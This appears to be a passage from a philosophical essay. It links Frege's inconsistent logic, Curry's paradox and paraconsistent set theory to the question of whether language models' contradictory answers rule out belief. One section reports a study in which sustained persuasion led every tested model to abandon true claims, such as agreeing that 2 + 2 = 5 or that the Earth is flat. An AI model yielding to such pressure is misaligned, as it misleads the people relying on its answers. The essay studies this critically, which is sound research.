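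The result that the axioms of arithmetic follow from Hume's principle in second-order logic is now called Frege's theorem, a name the logician George Boolos urged others to use. The philosopher Peter Geach claimed in 1955 that such a derivation was possible, and Charles Parsons made the point more explicitly in 1965. Crispin Wright carried out most of the derivation in 1983. Richard Kimberly Heck then examined whether Frege's own formal proofs could be read as deriving the axioms from Hume's principle. Heck (1995) explains in *Frege's Principle* that, although the proofs mention extensions throughout, they use them only for convenience once Hume's principle is in place. The only use that is hard to remove is in Frege's definition of ordered pairs, which none of his proofs of the axioms requires. Heck describes the formal role of Basic Law V as "ridiculously meager".

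Readers can therefore still learn from Frege's book, even though its axioms prove every arithmetical falsehood under classical logic. Most of the proofs Frege wrote down still work once a consistent premise replaces the inconsistent one. Heck and the others could establish this because Frege recorded what each theorem depended on. A language model's answers usually come without such a record. The medication program could trace a false claim about Valium to a planted rule because it stored its derivations, but someone who has only the four answers about codeine can't tell whether the third comes from a general mistake about opioids or is an isolated error.

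### What Hume's principle settles

Basic Law V and Hume's principle have the same form. Each gives the condition under which two concepts have the same associated object, which is an extension in Basic Law V and a number in Hume's principle. They differ in how many objects must exist for them to be true.

| Objects available | Extensions that Basic Law V requires | Numbers that Hume's principle requires |
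|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| as many as there are whole numbers | more than there are objects | no more than there are objects |

Hume's principle also fails in any finite world, because n objects would require n + 1 numbers, from 0 to n. But it can hold in an infinite world, such as one that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus one extra object. The number assigned to each finite selection is its ordinary count, and the number assigned to every infinite selection is the extra object. Any two infinite selections can be paired off one to one, so the principle is true. Geach and several others published models in the 1970s and 1980s which show that it is consistent with second-order logic. The proofs assume ordinary mathematics, so they wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted that arithmetic was consistent.

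Philosophers accept Frege's theorem but disagree about whether it achieves what Frege wanted, which depends on whether Hume's principle is a truth of logic or follows from the meaning of "number". Wright and Bob Hale have defended a revived logicism that starts from the principle. A common objection is that the principle implies that certain objects exist. When the knives and plates pair off, it is not so clear that this fact, by its meaning alone, guarantees that there is also an object, the number of knives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* discusses another difficulty, the bad company problem. Basic Law V has the same form as Hume's principle but is inconsistent, so a defender needs some reason other than its form to trust Hume's principle.

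Frege had his own reason for not adopting Hume's principle as an axiom. The principle determines whether the number of planets equals the number of things in another collection, but not whether the number of planets is Julius Caesar. Frege thought that anyone who claims numbers are objects should be able to say which objects they are, and he defined numbers as extensions to answer this question. Heck argues that Frege knew his proofs of the axioms of arithmetic needed only Hume's principle, and so gave up for a philosophical reason rather than a mathematical one. If that is right, Frege could have kept his arithmetic in 1902 and still reasonably thought, by his own standard, that he had lost his explanation of it.

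### Zermelo's restriction

Frege's Basic Law V implies that every condition determines a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Logicians call this principle naive comprehension. Naive set theory combines it with the rule that sets with the same members are identical. Russell's contradiction follows directly from naive comprehension.

In 1908 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo kept classical logic and restricted the principle. In his theory a condition can only pick out members of a set that already exists. Other axioms guarantee that some sets exist to start with, including a pair for any two things and an infinite set.

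Russell's argument then proves that there is no set of everything. For any set a, let r be the set of members of a that aren't members of themselves. If r were a member of a, it would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. So r is not a member of a, which means that a doesn't contain everything.

Zermelo's axioms and their later extensions, ZF and ZFC, have become the usual foundation of mathematics. Nobody has found a contradiction in them in more than a century of use, but there is still no proof beyond doubt that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Some natural collections are also too large to be sets in ZF, including the collection of all pairs, which was in effect Frege's number 2.

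An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on inconsistent mathematics calls such theories ad hoc in various ways. Many set theorists would reply that the restriction has a natural motivation. If sets are formed in stages, each set from things already available, there is never a stage at which everything is available. This reply makes sense of the axioms, though people mostly worked it out after accepting them.

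### A contradiction without "not"

The other response keeps naive comprehension and changes the logic. *Twist-Valued Models for Three-valued Paraconsistent Set Theory* (2019) presents the two strategies as opposites because only this one preserves the freedom to define sets by any condition. In a paraconsistent logic, Russell's set can be a glut, meaning that it both is and is not a member of itself. Because explosion fails, this contradiction does not imply unrelated claims about Paris.

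But naive comprehension also leads to triviality without explosion. In 1942 the American logician Haskell Curry published a paradox that doesn't use negation. In its version for sets, let c be the set of all x such that if x is a member of itself, then Paris is in Spain.

1. Suppose that c is a member of c.
2. Then c meets the condition for membership: if c is a member of c, then Paris is in Spain.
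3. From 1 and 2, Paris is in Spain.
4. We reached line 3 by supposing line 1, so we can drop the supposition and conclude: if c is a member of c, then Paris is in Spain.
5. Line 4 says that c meets the condition, so c is a member of c.
6. From 4 and 5, Paris is in Spain.

Any sentence could replace "Paris is in Spain", so the theory is trivial. The proof doesn't use the word "not" or infer anything from a contradiction. Geach concluded in 1955 that "a queer sort of negation" could not by itself save naive set theory, and that the rules for "if" had to change as well.

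The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sorts the possible changes by the step they reject. Some logicians give up modus ponens, which blocks line 6. Others reject contraction, the rule that shortens "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The argument relies on contraction because line 3 uses the supposition twice, once as a premise and once to unpack what membership of c means. Some opponents of contraction object to that double use. Others allow it but deny that deriving line 3 from line 1 establishes line 4.

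Small changes to the logic may not be enough to block these arguments. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic allows claims that are neither true nor false, and it avoids both Russell's paradox and the argument above. But we can define a weaker "if" in it, so that the new "if A then B" means the original "if A, then if A then B". The new "if" obeys both modus ponens and contraction, so the same argument works again, as Moh Shaw-Kwei pointed out in 1954. Even specialists have overlooked such problems. In 2006 five logicians, among them Graham Priest and Ross Brady, proposed a naive set theory in a paraconsistent logic, and Zach Weber proved in *Extensionality and restriction in naive set theory* (2010) that it was trivial.

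The same problem can arise in a belief set that isn't about sets. If an observer includes a rule that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says, and the language contains the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Paris is in Spain", the same argument works with truth in place of membership. Ordinary answers about codeine contain nothing like this, so the practical risk is small. Still, using a paraconsistent logic doesn't guarantee that a belief set is non-trivial.

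### Brady's proof

The usual way to prove that a theory is non-trivial is to build a structure in which every theorem holds and some sentence doesn't.

Priest's Logic of Paradox is a relatively easy case, because modus ponens already fails for its ordinary conditional. Suppose that "c is a member of c" is both true and false, and that "Paris is in Spain" is only false. Then "if c is a member of c, then Paris is in Spain", which in this logic means "c is not a member of c, or Paris is in Spain", is also both true and false. The claim that c is a member of itself therefore has the same value as the condition for membership, and line 6 doesn't follow. Greg Restall proved in 1992 that naive set theory is non-trivial in this logic. Omori (2015), in *Naive set theory based on dLP*, observes that the same proof still works if the logic is given a symbol that marks claims as consistent, like the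 symbols in the Brazilian logics.

But a theory without modus ponens is a poor tool for proving theorems. *On the comprehension schema in LP=>* (2013) describes a compromise that adds a stronger conditional to Priest's logic to tie each set more tightly to its definition. The resulting theory is non-trivial, but the conditions that define sets may not contain the new conditional. This restriction rules out a version of Curry's set built with that conditional, but by the paper's own account, it also means that comprehension isn't truly naive.

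Brady proved a more ambitious result in the late 1970s and published it in 1989. He showed that naive set theory is non-trivial in a logic whose conditional obeys modus ponens. In this theory, any condition can define a set, even one that mentions the set being defined. The logic lacks contraction, so Curry's argument fails in it. To prove non-triviality, Brady constructed a very long sequence of three-valued structures in which the theorems hold but some sentences do not.

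Russell's contradiction is a theorem of this theory. According to *Towards a Paraconsistent Quantum Set Theory* (2015), the theory also proves that the set of all ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to continue counting past infinity, both is and is not a member of itself. Weber and others have since rebuilt much of ordinary set theory on this basis, including the arithmetic of infinite numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Brady's construction could revive Frege's project. If Russell's contradiction doesn't make every statement provable, naive set theory might provide a foundation for mathematics that is close to pure logic.

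Non-triviality isn't enough to support that suggestion. A theory could leave one sentence unproved and still prove that 0 = 1, so anyone who wants a foundation for arithmetic must also show which false equations the theory doesn't prove. Brady's proof also relies on infinite sequences from ordinary set theory. It shows that his theory is non-trivial if ordinary set theory is consistent, and gives no independent reason to prefer his theory. Mathematicians who accept ZF can already work in it with classical logic.

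*Paraconsistent and Paracomplete Zermelo-Fraenkel Set Theory* (2022) argues that most work on paraconsistent set theory has remained speculative because of a preoccupation with naive comprehension. It separates whether membership can have gluts and gaps from which sets exist, two choices that the debate had usually tied together. Its theory allows gluts and gaps but keeps a Zermelo-style restriction on which sets exist, and it has a model built inside ZFC. The contradictions it represents are therefore deliberate, unlike the one that followed from Frege's axioms without his knowledge.

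## Do contradictory answers rule out belief?

People can use an inconsistent theory without believing all of it, but a chatbot seems to speak for itself, so when its answers contradict each other, an observer may suspect that it has no beliefs. Some philosophers have made a careful argument for this conclusion. Others reply that people also contradict themselves, sometimes reasonably.

### How much coherence a believer needs

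Interpretationism, which Chalmers calls interpretivism, is the view that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett defended versions of it. On this view, a system's behaviour must be at least minimally coherent for it to have beliefs, because an interpretation has to explain that behaviour. If a man says it is raining, leaves his umbrella at home, remarks on the dry weather and puts on a raincoat, no set of beliefs about the weather explains what he does.

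The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, describes a range of views about how coherent a system must be to have beliefs. On the strictest, its choices must satisfy all the axioms of decision theory. Few people would meet this standard, since experiments suggest that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A more plausible view, which Goldstein traces to Lewis, attributes to a system the beliefs and desires that approximately fit its behaviour in the most natural way. On this view, isolated lapses in coherence don't rule out belief. Whether a system has beliefs depends on how common the lapses are and whether something other than belief explains its behaviour better.

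In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply a similar standard and don't reach a verdict. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

### Three views of a horse race

Goldstein, writing alone, argues that next-word prediction conflicts with coherence in principle, however large the model. We can restate his abstract example with two horses, A and B, in one race. Suppose a model's next-word probabilities reflect three views of the race, each coherent.

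| View | Weight the model gives it | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose also that the model always writes its most probable answer. Asked about A, it writes "30%", which has a probability of 0.4 against 0.3 for each rival. Asked about B, it writes "40%". Asked whether either horse will win, it writes "30%", because views 2 and 3 both give that answer and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the 0.4 for 70%. The third answer should be the sum of the first two. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on A for 30 dollars and a ticket on B for 40, buy a ticket on "A or B" from it for 30, and keep 40 dollars whichever horse wins, if each winning ticket pays 100 dollars.

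A person torn between the same three views would average them, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and their sum, 46%, for either. Picking the most probable answer to each question separately does not guarantee that the numbers add up, and drawing answers at random makes the problem worse.

The same construction works for choices. If the ranking A > B > C has a weight of 0.4, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A have 0.2 each, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could keep offering it swaps from A to C to B and back to A indefinitely, charging a small fee each time.

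The argument assumes that a model's probabilities for different sentences reflect a single view of what the sentences mean, and that the model stays uncertain which answer to write. Goldstein defends both assumptions by appeal to training. A model that avoided the inconsistency by forcing some answers to fit others would predict human writing badly. For example, if "no" were more likely for A and for B, the model could answer "no" with certainty when asked about "A or B", but many writers accept "A or B". Training also penalises extreme predictions.

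Goldstein concludes that interpretationists should doubt whether models could ever have beliefs. When people break the rules of probability, we can usually blame noise or a particular bias in a mind that otherwise acts on its beliefs and desires. He thinks a model's lapses need no such explanation, because the probability of the words already explains why the model wrote them.

### Testing Goldstein's argument

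Goldstein's horse race example describes a model that answers at once. A model that reasons first can write out the three views, average them and report 21%, and by then it may put almost all its probability on one number. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated a stock question, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer. This is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's expectation that a model's distribution over answers will stay spread out. The model's answers were still slightly incoherent, but probably not for the reason in his example.

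The size of the failure also matters, because a model that is "never ideally rational" can still be very nearly rational. If all of a model's answers come within a fraction of a percentage point of a coherent set, an interpreter who attributes that set to the model loses almost no accuracy. Mistral Small's answers were about 20 points away on average, so Goldstein's doubt has much more force there, at least for that kind of question.

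His claim that word probabilities leave nothing for beliefs to explain is the weakest step. Someone can know that a model writes probable words without knowing which words are probable. In the tests with one hidden number per case, an observer who attributed to a model the belief that a patient was probably ill could predict its later decisions about that patient. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) contains a similar argument about a model that made up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. It is easier to explain what the model wrote by supposing that it intended the name to stand for Robespierre than by going through its computations. Similarly, talk of a person's beliefs would still be useful if we had a full account of their neurons.

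Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the general mistake the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to conclude that a system only predicts words from the fact that developers trained it to do so. This overlooks later training for other goals and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what it does. Goldstein anticipates part of this objection, noting that even after further training a model still picks outputs by their probability, whereas a person picks actions by their expected value. He is right about the mechanism, but training that rewards useful answers makes them probable, so the two ways of choosing may often select the same thing, though experiments are needed to show how often.

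### A core of consistency

Chalmers thinks models can have many quasi-beliefs even though their answers are unstable. He writes that "a core of consistency is enough" for an interpreter to start attributing them, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have any. On this view, the codeine model quasi-believes that Paris is in France but may have no quasi-belief about whether codeine causes dependence.

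This position is sensible, but an observer could make it true of almost any respondent by calling the consistent answers the core and ignoring the rest. To avoid that, the observer has to name the core subjects in advance and then check answers that nobody has seen yet. The coin-tossing model would fail this check, although some of its answers will always agree by chance.

Some critics object to the term "quasi-belief" rather than the claim behind it. The prefix suggests something roughly like a human belief, which hides how different a model's state may be and how much the differences vary between situations. One critic compares quasi-belief to rationalisation, which closely imitates reasoning but which nobody would call "quasi-rationality". The danger is that readers will extrapolate from human belief to a model's behaviour. A doctor who believes that codeine can cause dependence will answer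 a question about it correctly, warn patients and hesitate before renewing a prescription, whereas a model might only answer the question correctly.

Chalmers's definition doesn't justify that extrapolation, since it covers only what the behaviour supports. But readers will extrapolate, because people use the word "belief" to predict behaviour they haven't seen. A more careful observer would say which kinds of behaviour an attribution has predicted, for instance that it holds for direct questions and recommendations about screening but hasn't been tested in long conversations.

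Congdon complains that the term only postpones the question. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them, but he feels that modern models differ from it in kind. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. They may, but their decision would not change the codeine model's answers.

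Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, argue that models do have beliefs. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, their argument starts from the fact that people literally and reliably describe chatbots as answering questions. Answering is a mental act that presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the description also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions. Contradictions don't undermine this argument, since a person can answer a question and contradict the answer later. But while the argument supports the claim that some beliefs lie behind the codeine answers, it doesn't settle whether the model believes that codeine can cause dependence.

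### Which models ought to be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are arational, meaning that no norms of rationality apply to them. A toaster is arational, so burning the bread doesn't make it irrational. If language models are arational too, contradictions in their answers are not failures of reason.

For Hofweber and colleagues, the answer depends on what a model's internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. A model trained only to predict text does its job if it matches the text, even where the text contradicts itself. Truth is therefore not the standard for its internal states, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. People differ because they learn from the world,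 which contains no contradictions.

Developers train chatbots further, often by having people rate the answers. If the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become a standard for the model's internal states, which can then be beliefs that ought to be consistent. Feeding a model camera images, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect.

A contradiction from such a model may still mean either that the model falls short of the norm of consistency or that it accurately learned contradictory text. Hofweber, Hase and others tried to separate the two by training a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, much as Betz and Richardson's models tracked disagreement among simulated authors. Some contradictions are therefore signs of accurate learning.

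Awkwardly, the account implies that if two models had identical weights, but only one had got them through training for truth, only that one would have beliefs. Both would still give the same answers, so an observer who wants to predict those answers can ignore the difference. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, so the link between training and truth is indirect.

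Hofweber and colleagues also offer a definition of how strongly a model believes a claim p. They add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing when someone asks whether p is the case, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

cr(p) = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "sure" 0.1, "no" 0.2 and a refusal to answer 0.1, the strength of belief is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The formula doesn't require the values for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. The authors leave out this requirement deliberately, because they think a rational believer should meet it but that a model can have beliefs without doing so. The definition only covers models that answer sincerely. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, also doubt that anyone can derive degrees of belief in claims from the probabilities of words.

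### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Most contradictions in this debate arise between sessions, but a model can also abandon a claim within one conversation. People are hard to argue out of some beliefs, even when they can't answer the argument, because so much else depends on those beliefs. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to any claims in this way.

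The researchers chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The claims differ in how much depends on them. Arithmetic underlies every measurement, while the researchers describe Madrid as the most peripheral case. They presented a false statement, such as "2 + 2 = 5", to eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, and every model rejected it. They then pressed each model for 20 turns without offering any evidence about the claim itself. In some turns they appealed to friendship and trust. In others they argued that the model only repeats its training data and so can't be sure of anything, or used its earlier concessions against it.

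Every model gave way on some path, the October models typically within 3 to 8 turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable. Some of the February models resisted the appeals to friendship, and some pointed out the inconsistency and rejected the user's premise. But they too yielded to arguments that they were in no position to know anything. They conceded a general point, such as that their confidence is only a matter of statistics, and then applied it to the particular claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models' resistance depended on the quality of the arguments, and that the models therefore treated even arithmetic as open to debate.

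The test is good at finding weaknesses but poor at measuring them. The researchers ran each conversation five times and marked a turn as a failure if the model failed it in any run. With 20 turns, a model has 100 opportunities to slip on each claim. If it had an independent 1% chance of slipping each time, it would fail at least once 63% of the time. Turns in one conversation are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The results also group suspending judgement with asserting the falsehood, though suspending judgement is much milder.

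The authors acknowledge that they did not test whether models give up peripheral claims sooner, and that they did not put people through the same conversations. They also note that no model, at the point where it gave way, kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. But that is nearly true by definition, because a model that kept the claim would not have counted as giving way.

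Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these claims did not have core status under these conditions. This doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs, because a person can believe something and be talked out of it. The results do undermine any assumption that a belief attributed to a model in a fresh session will hold in a long, hostile one.

### The author who expects mistakes

The arguments so far treat inconsistency as a defect that a believer may have in small amounts. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a case where it doesn't seem to be a defect. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them. The author also believes, and writes in the preface, that some mistakes surely remain, as in any long book, so the author's beliefs can't all be true.

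An author can reasonably believe each statement in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Suppose the book contains 300 independent statements and the author is rightly 99% sure of each. The chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the author should be about 95% sure that there is a mistake somewhere. These probabilities are coherent. The inconsistency appears only when we round each one up to a plain "yes". To remove it, the author would have to withdraw a statement that is almost certainly true or claim that the book has no mistakes, which is true of almost no book.

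Many philosophers conclude that a rational person may have inconsistent beliefs. Others deny that high confidence is enough for belief, or hold that the author believes only that each statement is very likely. On any of these views, the author shouldn't reason as explosion allows. Joining all 300 statements with "and" gives a claim that is only 5% likely, which is a good reason to be wary of adjunction, the rule that Jaśkowski's logic drops.

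The preface paradox excuses inconsistent beliefs mainly in large sets of claims. If a set of claims can't all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With 301 claims, each can still be over 99% likely. With three, nobody with coherent probabilities can be more than two-thirds sure of every one, and for a claim and its negation the limit is one half. Someone with coherent probabilities who believes only what they are at least 90% sure of can therefore have an inconsistent set of ten or more beliefs, but not an inconsistent set of three.

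A model that answers 10,000 questions with 99% accuracy, and also answers "yes" when asked whether it makes mistakes, is in the same position as the author. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the model has no beliefs. The comparison is weaker for the codeine model. If it is about two-thirds sure of each of its three conflicting answers, its view may be coherent, and the yes-or-no format may have created the contradiction. If it is 95% sure of each, its probabilities are incoherent, and the preface case doesn't justify them.

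Goldstein discusses some philosophers who think people may believe whatever answer seems most likely to them, and on this view the unsure codeine model would be blameless. Others distinguish the book's author from someone who believes that each ticket in a lottery will lose while knowing that one will win. The author may well know that each statement in the book is true, but the ticket-holder clearly doesn't know that any given ticket will lose. Goldstein points out that a model's inconsistent answers can come from uncertainty like the author's or like the ticket-holder's, so even people who excuse the author need not excuse the model.

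### Beliefs in separate compartments

In 1982 David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own past beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three, and the codeine answers have the same structure. Lewis was sure of the directions, so the preface paradox wouldn't justify his inconsistency.

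Lewis suggested that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments. Each was consistent, and different fragments guided him in different situations, perhaps one when he gave directions in town and another when he thought about train journeys. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never drew absurd conclusions from them. He corrected his beliefs once he noticed the conflict.

Robert Stalnaker proposed something similar in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, a person can be in several belief states at once, each a disposition to act in certain circumstances, and much reasoning consists of combining them. More recently, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have represented a person by a table that lists the information available for each purpose. Someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one, because the information is available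 for checking the answer but not for finding it.

Language models have the same gap. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can't answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Larger models have this problem less often. It is natural to describe the smaller model as having the information for one kind of question but not for another.

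Whether sessions are fragments depends on why their answers differ. In Lewis's case, something about his situation activated each fragment. If two sessions have identical prompts and a random draw produces "yes" in one and "no" in the other, nothing in the situation selected the answer, so the sessions are not fragments in his sense.

A session becomes more like a separate body of belief as it grows. Goldstein calls this the agent of the context, as opposed to the agent of the model. Once a model has written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, both numbers are in its context and it can answer that A or B is 70% likely, so his argument against coherence no longer applies. A commenter on the Substack blog pauldfr suggests that it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs for a whole model, and that beliefs belong to agents that we can distinguish roughly by conversation. The experiment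 with branching reasoning gives this view some support, but it also suggests that different sessions tend to have similar beliefs.

Prompt wordings are better candidates for fragments. Dragonevskiy's small models were much more coherent within one question format than across two, as we would expect if they were divided into consistent fragments. GPT-OSS-120B's stable answers also depended on which question it was asked. To show that the formats select real fragments, a researcher would have to find that each format produces a whole group of connected answers, and that those answers also guide what the model does in that format. Dragonevskiy's results come mostly from single claims, and some apparent fragments may come only from the ambiguity of "not".

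Seeing related questions in one prompt can make a model's answers more coherent, much as Lewis corrected his beliefs about the streets once he considered them together. But Lewis's correction lasted, while a model's old answers usually return in the next session. Goldstein asks whether a person would count as rational if their bets agreed only while they remembered the earlier ones. Such a person would at least be easy to deal with during a single conversation. Fragmentation explains how a model can contradict itself and still have beliefs, but observers have to test which wordings and situations bring out which beliefs.

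### Four tests of the comparison with inconsistent theories

The early calculus, Bohr's atom and Frege's logic were all useful despite charges of inconsistency, so we might hope that a model's contradictory answers are useful too. This comparison treats the answers as the theory and the observer as the physicist, so it can show whether the answers are usable, but not whether the model believes them.

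| Question | Inconsistent theories | A model's answers | Like or unlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims fixed? | Frege's were, and Bohr's mostly | They change with wording and session | Unlike |
| Does anyone know where the contradiction is? | Yes, once a critic had found it | Often which answers conflict, rarely why | Unlike |
| Does anyone control the inferences? | The calculus and Bohr's atom had skilled users | Only if the observer does it | Unlike |
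| Is there independent success? | Tangents, spectral lines, surviving proofs | Yes, on questions that people can check | Like |

Everyone who reads Frege's book finds the same axioms. A model's weights are just as fixed, but nobody can read its claims directly from them, and different wordings of the questions can produce different lists of claims. The calculus is a closer match because mathematicians agreed on the steps, though they never agreed on what o was. On subjects where a model gives the same answer under every wording, such as the location of Paris, its claims are effectively fixed and this difference from Frege's axioms disappears.

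Russell could derive the contradiction in Frege's system in a few lines, and Berkeley could identify the step at which Newton went from treating o as nonzero to treating it as zero. An observer who finds that a language model gives three conflicting answers about codeine has only partly located the contradiction, because without a record of derivations like Frege's, the observer can't tell what produced the error.

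The early calculus and Bohr's model of the atom were inconsistent, but skilled users avoided drawing absurd conclusions from them. A language model's contradictions usually don't lead to absurd conclusions either, but only because separate sessions don't share their answers. The model is more like Frege, who worked for years without running into the contradiction in his system or knowing it was there.

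Within a session, a model can reason from its earlier answers, but when claims conflict it sometimes keeps the wrong one. Bohr kept the fact that atoms are stable and limited the general rule about radiation that conflicted with it. The models that Sokol and colleagues argued out of 2 + 2 = 4 instead gave up the fact to keep a vague general point about knowledge. The February models that rejected the user's premise behaved more like Bohr, at least until later turns.

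Models do have independent success. Observers can check their answers against maps, textbooks and experiments, and GPT-4o correctly rejected the planted falsehoods about opioids that the medication program derived. But this evidence is weaker than Bohr's in one respect. The helium ratio tested the same formula that gave the hydrogen levels, so success with one element supported the theory for the other. A model's correct answer about Valium may come from a sentence it saw many times in training, and it gives little reason to trust the model on a drug that few people have written about. Success on one subject supports answers on another only to the extent that both depend on something shared, and researchers have to establish that for each subject.
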